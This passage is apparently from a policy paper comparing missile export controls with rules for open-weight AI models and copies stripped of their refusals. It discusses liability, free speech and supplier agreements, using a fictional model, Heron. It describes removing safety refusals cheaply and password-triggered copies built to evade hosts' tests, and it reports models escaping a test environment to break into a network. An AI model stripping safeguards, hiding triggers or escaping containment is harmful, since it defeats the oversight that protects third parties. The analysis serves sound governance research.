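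The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The provision seems aimed at models acting on their own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network without being instructed to (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The provision may not apply to a model stripped of its safeguards that attacks a hospital at its user's request, because the user intended the attack. In October, Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

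A model bill for state legislatures by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, comes closest to a capability rule. It defines a frontier model partly by whether the model could kill people or disrupt critical infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. The definition covers what the model can do, "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". A model's refusals would not affect its classification, so an original and a copy with its safeguards removed would normally fall in the same class. Models built for a single task in a restricted setting are exempt.

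The wording clearly covers a model to which someone has already added dangerous abilities, but it is unclear whether it also covers a harmless model that someone could fine-tune into a dangerous one. The broader reading would resemble the MTCR Annex's "usable in" test, and under it a developer could face liability for abilities its model did not have at release.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

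The June order on Anthropic's models changed the argument over open models by giving foreign customers a reason to doubt that American hosted models would stay available. The August letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office says the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" encourages customers to adopt open-weight models from China. This is plausible because nobody else can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers. But the order lasted only 18 days, and Chinese open models were already popular.

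Hedlin lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September 2026. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority and warns that it will otherwise lose the field to China. Better American models could attract companies and ordinary users, who would benefit from stronger safeguards. Attackers would have no reason to switch, because they can keep using whichever open model works best for them.

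Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories "the global default" for open weights and proposes a *safe harbor*, which would protect those who publish open weights from liability. The liability bills take the opposite approach. A safe harbor would remove the uncertainty that Reason complained about in SB 1047, but it would also weaken developers' incentive to make refusals hard to remove, unless the protection depended on doing so. Both sides treat publication as one decision with one set of consequences, whereas *Beyond the Binary* argues against dividing models simply into open and closed ones.

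China's government has encouraged open releases. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for open-source cooperation across borders. The following month the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for spreading AI through the economy that supported open-source communities and urged universities to give credit for contributions to them. But a safety framework published in September 2025 under the guidance of China's internet regulator warned that open models could help criminals train malicious ones.

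China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there has to control the chatbot's output, but the rules have little effect on what a foreigner does with downloaded weights. An American restriction on publishing weights would not cover some of the most capable open models, which are Chinese, unless China adopted a similar restriction. Chinese policy gives the country's companies reasons to keep publishing weights.

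### Would a licence to publish weights be constitutional?

A law requiring approval before release, such as the MONITOR Act, would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Opponents can argue that publishing weights is a way of sharing research, and that requiring a licence to publish is a *prior restraint*, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case accepted a similar argument about encryption source code, but the court later withdrew the panel's opinion.

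Supporters of licensing can reply that people run weights rather than read them, and a later case supports this argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that computer code could be speech but treated the order as a restriction on what the program did. They therefore applied a more lenient test, which asks whether a rule serves a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

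Preventing attacks with weapons of mass destruction would easily count as a substantial interest, but the government would have more trouble showing that the restriction helped. If people could download an equally capable Chinese model, a judge might doubt that restricting an American publisher made anyone safer.

A rule that allowed an open-weight model with refusals but banned the same model without them may be harder to defend in court than a computing threshold. A computing threshold would treat the two versions alike, but it would not depend on the model's output. A rule based on refusals would depend on which questions the model answers, so challengers could call it a restriction on content, which courts usually judge much more strictly. The government would answer that it was regulating dangerous assistance, not opinions. No court appears to have decided whether model weights count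 as speech.

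## Which missile controls could work on modified open models

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the success or failure of arms control agreements partly to two properties of the technology they cover. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

Both properties affect whether governments can check that others are keeping an agreement. If a weapon resembles a civilian product, governments need close inspections or very good intelligence to catch cheating. If the technology has many uses, inspectors checking one weapon may learn secrets about other weapons and commercial products, so governments are reluctant to admit them. When both conditions hold, an agreement needs inspections that governments will not accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this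 combination the "dead zone".

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, and split some of them into periods, which gave 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, including drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement covering any of those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe judged that 23 of the 29 cases strongly supported the theory. That count is probably generous, because they devised the theory and also rated the cases. For instance, they counted motor vehicles as strong support, although they mentioned no negotiations over them.

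Rockets are a better test because space launchers and missiles became easier to tell apart over time. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the two governments discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the United States therefore asked to inspect both programmes. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space launchers had become larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles stood in hardened silos. American analysts could now distinguish them, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on long-range missiles. Reconnaissance satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets had a separate effect.

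That change helped with counting finished missiles in superpower arsenals, but not with deciding whether to license a rocket motor for a country with a young space programme. India's SLV-3 space launcher and its Agni missile, for example, shared a first stage. The MTCR's founders faced this older licensing problem and avoided it by not trying to distinguish launchers from missiles.

### Rockets and open models on the two measures

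Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by physical characteristics, development, deployment and speed of conversion. They judge integration by range of uses and cost. On most of these measures, an open model and a copy with its safeguards removed are harder to control than a space launcher and a missile.

| Measure | Launch vehicle and missile | Open-weight model and stripped copy |
|---|---|---|
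| Physical characteristics | Similar stages and engines, but a missile adds a re-entry vehicle | Same file format and size |
| Development | Mostly shared until weapon flight tests | Shared until the final fine-tuning |
| Deployment | Launch pads for one, silos or trucks for the other | Any computer with enough memory |
| Conversion speed | Usually years | Minutes to hours |
| Range of uses | Satellites or strikes | Almost any work with text or code |
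| Cost of another unit | High | Close to zero |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They write about military AI and reason that telling it apart from civilian AI would require access to the inner workings of systems that governments and companies want to keep secret.

Publishing the weights removes part of that problem, because an inspector who downloads a public model learns nothing its developer wanted to hide. Anyone can ask a public copy harmful questions and see whether it refuses, so stripped copies are easy to identify on a hosting site, though almost impossible to find on somebody's own computer. Governments can therefore detect many violations of a rule on stripped copies, but usually only after the copies have begun to spread.

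Research on AI and arms control has rarely covered missile exports. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, but the MTCR is not one of them. No published study appears to have applied missile export controls to derivative models. The following comparison of five rules is therefore an untested inference from the history of missile controls and the evidence on open models.

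### One release under five rules

Suppose an American company publishes Heron, a fictional model that is among the most capable open-weight models. The company has trained Heron to refuse harmful requests. Two days after the release, someone in another country removes the refusals for a few hundred dollars and uploads the modified model under a pseudonym. By the end of the week, other people have compressed that copy to run on cheaper computers, and a criminal group has downloaded it to help with ransomware attacks.

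| Rule | Missile counterpart | Who must comply | Evidence they need | What evades it | Lawful use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rule before release | Category I | The developer | Tests of Heron without its refusals | Foreign releases, theft, abilities the tests miss | All local use of a model that fails |
| Rule on the derivative alone | Control on software for turning aircraft into drones | Whoever modifies Heron | The copy's origin and its loss of refusals | Pseudonyms, private use | Security testing and safety research |
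| End-use rule | The US rule on rocket projects | Anyone who knowingly helps a forbidden user | Knowledge of the user or purpose | Anonymous downloads, false statements | Little, apart from dealings with wrongly suspected users |
| Duties on hosts and distributors | Limits on freight forwarding and finance for weapons projects | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Tests of uploaded models | Foreign hosts, direct file sharing | Research copies, unless vetted users can get them |
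| Supplier agreement | The MTCR | Member governments, through their own laws | A shared test and threshold | Suppliers outside the agreement | Local use in countries that cannot train their own models |

### Testing the base model before release

Under a capability rule, the company would run a worst-case test on a copy of Heron without its refusals, and officials would classify the model by the result. Officials similarly assess a missile under the MTCR as if its tanks were full, and ignore limits programmed into its guidance computer. A developer could still get a model below the threshold by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. This is closer to fitting a missile with a smaller tank, because simple tampering would not remove the limit.

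If Heron failed the test, the company could offer it only from its own servers. The criminal group would then have to steal the weights, get around the hosted model's safeguards or use another model. Of the rules on a single company or user, only this one raises *p*, the cost of obtaining the permitted version in the conversion-cost formula.

*Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes several tiers of release, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory reviews will be ineffective without a ban on models that fail. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users, while others would download the weights elsewhere.

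Peng's objection is strongest when an equally capable model, perhaps a Chinese one, is already online. A capability rule in one country is therefore most useful for the few models that would be more capable than any open-weight model already released.

The test can also underestimate Heron, since someone may find a better way to use it a year later, when the company cannot recall it. Regulators could lower the threshold to allow for this, but they would then block more harmless models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

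### Regulating the stripped copy

A rule covering only the modified model would let the company publish Heron but forbid others to publish it without its refusals. The MTCR treats manned aircraft similarly, controlling the specialised software that turns them into drones but not the aircraft themselves. This is reasonable for aircraft because converting them takes equipment and skill that a government can look for, whereas removing Heron's refusals takes a few hours and ordinary software.

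Prosecutors would have trouble identifying the person who modified Heron, who is in another country and used a pseudonym. They might also have trouble proving where the copy came from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a *model card*, a page describing the model, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had influenced theirs.

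Such a rule could also discourage refusal training, because it would not apply to a developer that released a model with no refusals to remove. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring refusals in every capable open model, but they would then have to define which requests a model must refuse and how often. One argument for such a requirement is the *Tech Policy Press* article's fair point that a safeguard can be worth having even if some people will remove it. Refusals still stop users who can't remove them and won't look for a copy without them.

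The rule would need exemptions for developers' worst-case tests, for security researchers and for people who weaken refusals by accident. An exemption for private research would be easy to abuse, since a model on a researcher's private computer looks the same as one on a criminal's.

### Asking what the user intends

The company that posts Heron knows nothing about the criminal group, so an end-use rule that depends on the company's knowledge would not stop the download.

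Developers have already tried a private version of this approach in their licences and usage policies. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2 per cent of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy, while 61.4 per cent used permissive open-source licences, which allow few restrictions on use. Even a clear prohibition may have little effect. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

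End-use rules would work better on services that involve a known customer. A consultant who adapted Heron for the ransomware group, or a company that sold the group specialist training data, would know much more about the intended use than the original developer. Speier had a similar concern about American advice on Indian rockets. End-use rules also fit Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. They acknowledge that governments can then respond only after the damage has occurred.

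### Duties on hosting sites

A hosting site can remove Heron's stripped copy without identifying the person who made it. The site can compare new uploads with a list of known files, but compressing the weights or changing a few of them produces a file that doesn't match. The site has to run each model and check its answers to a standard set of harmful requests to find altered copies.

Testing every model on a hosting site seems affordable. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. At an assumed average of $1 of computing per model, a site could test all of them once for about $2 million, and it could skip models too weak to be dangerous. But uploaders would adapt, for example by training a copy to refuse unless the user first typed a password, and that copy would pass the test.

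The main weakness of removal is that a determined group could still get Heron's copy from a foreign site or through direct file sharing, so it would mostly deter casual users. Closing the few accounts that repackage most modified models might also reduce supply for a while.

Heavy penalties would encourage hosts to remove any model they have doubts about, including models that security testers and researchers need. Hosts could offer those models to vetted users, much as the US government lets registered laboratories hold dangerous pathogens. Vetting would work less well for models than for pathogens, because any one user could leak the file to everyone.

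### An agreement among supplier governments

Under a supplier agreement, governments would address the problem of an equally capable Chinese model by applying the same capability rule to their own developers. They would need a common test, a threshold they could revise quickly, and a promise not to permit a release that another member had refused on safety grounds.

Compliance would be unusually easy to check because a developer cannot publish weights in secret. Other members would learn of a release within hours and could test the model themselves. The agreement would therefore avoid much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe, at least for models that have already been released. Enforcement would be harder, because a forbidden release would supply everyone rather than the single buyer armed by a forbidden missile sale. A government could also arrange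 an anonymous leak and deny responsibility.

It is unclear whether China would join. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported the same month that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. If China restricts exports to protect its own advantage, it may not want to coordinate with its main rival, but it would have the legal means to do so.

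Earlier arrangements give some reasons for pessimism. Wasil and colleagues describe accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods that decides by consensus. The MTCR's consensus rule also stopped the American drone proposal in 2018. The MTCR took more than four years to negotiate even though it began with seven friendly governments, whereas the two most important members of an AI agreement would be rivals from the start.

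Countries without strong developers would also want something in return for losing access. The 1993 US policy let new MTCR members keep their space launchers, and an AI agreement could offer cheap, reliable access to hosted models, though such a promise from the American government would be harder to believe after the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

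### How much speed and copying matter

Converting a launcher into a missile usually takes years, which leaves time for the kind of pressure that helped end Condor II. Heron's stripped copy appears in two days. Nobody could negotiate, impose sanctions or even hold a meeting of supplier governments in that time, so any decision about the stripped copy has to come before Heron's release.

Cheap copying makes the number of people who can do the conversion more important. Suppose a ban on stripped copies deterred each of the 1,055 accounts that published original modified models in the 10a Labs count with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would stop is

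0.99¹⁰⁵⁵ ≈ 0.000025,

or about 1 in 40,000. A ban that almost everyone obeyed would reduce the number of stripped models and make them harder to find, but it would almost certainly fail to keep the model's abilities from spreading. For missiles, the same rate of obedience would be a great success, because each violator would have to build its own rockets.

Early mistakes matter more because released weights cannot be recalled. Russia could ship India a few cryogenic engines and still withhold the know-how to make more. Heron's weights do not wear out, and they need no further help from the developer. A government that changes its mind after the release can do little more than slow new downloads.

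Modified models also have no equivalent of a missile launch. Other countries can see a missile's test flights, but a criminal group can test Heron in private as often as it likes. Investigators may find traces after an attack but be unable to tell which model the attackers used, or whether they used one.

### Few makers, few distributors

AI is easier to control than it would seem from the stripped copies alone, because training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can make one. If ten developers could make Heron and each had a 99 per cent chance of obeying a release rule, the chance that all ten would obey would be about 90 per cent. This crudely assumes that the developers decide independently, and a Chinese company would not obey an American rule at all. But ten developers are far fewer than 1,055 accounts, so a rule on developers is more promising than one on modifiers.

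The companies are also easy to find because they need large data centres and usually announce their releases. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Two governments could therefore supervise most of the computers able to train such models, whereas dozens of countries can now make rocket parts.

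Even so, more companies will probably be able to match Heron as training methods improve, so a rule that blocked its release would help only for a limited time. A delay of a few months could still be useful if software companies used closed models during that time to find and fix the flaws that Heron would help attackers exploit. The same delay would be less useful against biological weapons, where the defence may be a new vaccine or a stockpile of masks.

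### Khawam's case for chokepoints

Joe Khawam advised the State Department on export controls and now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, according to Just Security. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied only at the right *chokepoints*, the stages where a government can still restrict access. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an earlier Just Security article under his name, argues that the debate over chips and weights has led people to neglect export controls on model outputs.

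The thesis fits the history of missile controls, which worked best on items that buyers could not easily make, such as engines and the know-how to build them. For Heron, however, several possible controls would come too late or target the wrong thing. Restricting advanced chips may delay the next model of its kind, but a single older chip is enough to remove Heron's refusals. Controls on outputs can work when a company hosts the model and can see its answers, but nobody monitors the answers when a copy without refusals runs on a private computer.

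That leaves the decision to publish, which US export law currently exempts for most software. The government would have to narrow the exemption before BIS could control publication, and would then face the First Amendment challenge.

Some analysts doubt that chokepoints will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, citing more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market in chips. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Both are right that a control will leak, but India's long wait for its own cryogenic engine shows that a leaky control can still cause delay. Preventing a dangerous release is also a more modest aim than deciding which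 country leads in AI.

### Does restricting open weights make AI less safe?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open Weight Paradox* that restrictions on open models may move risk elsewhere without reducing it. If people cannot get open models from companies that cooperate with regulators, they may turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or informal channels that nobody monitors. Countries without large data centres would depend more on American and Chinese companies. A study he cites found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips used for AI.

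His evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of advanced chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on chips and workplace software, but they do not show that withholding a model such as Heron would lead to more attacks, since a criminal who turns to a weaker model has lost some ability even if nobody monitors how it is used.

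Gomes also points out that customers can weaken a closed model's safety training through its provider's fine-tuning service, which cost less than $0.20 in one experiment. This is a better argument for supervising such services than for publishing weights.

Gomes would keep weights open and put controls in the hardware. Chips would record training runs and limit the computing available to anyone who could not prove that a task was authorised. Such chips could help to detect the training of a large new model. They would do little to stop people from removing Heron's refusals, because that takes so little computing that it would resemble many harmless jobs. Older chips without the controls would also remain in use for years, a problem Gomes acknowledges.

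Gomes is more persuasive about access. A government that blocks Heron could reduce the harm to hospitals, universities and poorer countries by subsidising a monitored, hosted version. He accepts that this would keep more activity where someone can audit it, but users who cannot send data abroad would still lose access.

### Are nonproliferation analogies misleading?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to borrowing from arms control more generally. It gives three reasons why AI differs from nuclear weapons:

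- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb.
- Making a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as effectively.
- Possessing even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

The article concludes that a group of exporters can succeed only if it controls something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the related difficulty that people can copy weights without any of the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material, and notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build.

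*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ a great deal. Researchers use the nuclear analogy to describe strategic problems precisely, to learn which policies to avoid, and to take ambitious proposals seriously. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. These are good reasons to study the precedent, but they give little support for copying a particular rule.

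The missile precedent avoids two of the three objections. The value of a rocket rises gradually with its range, payload and accuracy, and governments still managed to agree on a threshold. Rockets also have no rare ingredient comparable to plutonium. The MTCR's members relied on their lead in engines, materials and know-how, and their controls became less effective as other countries caught up. A lead in training AI models could give the same kind of temporary control, though probably for months or a few years instead of decades.

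The objection about general use applies fully to open models. A country denied a launcher can pay someone else to launch its satellites, and few of its citizens will notice, but a strict rule on open models would affect programmers, doctors, teachers and many others who have no interest in weapons. A rule as cautious as Category I would probably do far more harm than it prevented, so the threshold would have to be high enough to exempt most open models.
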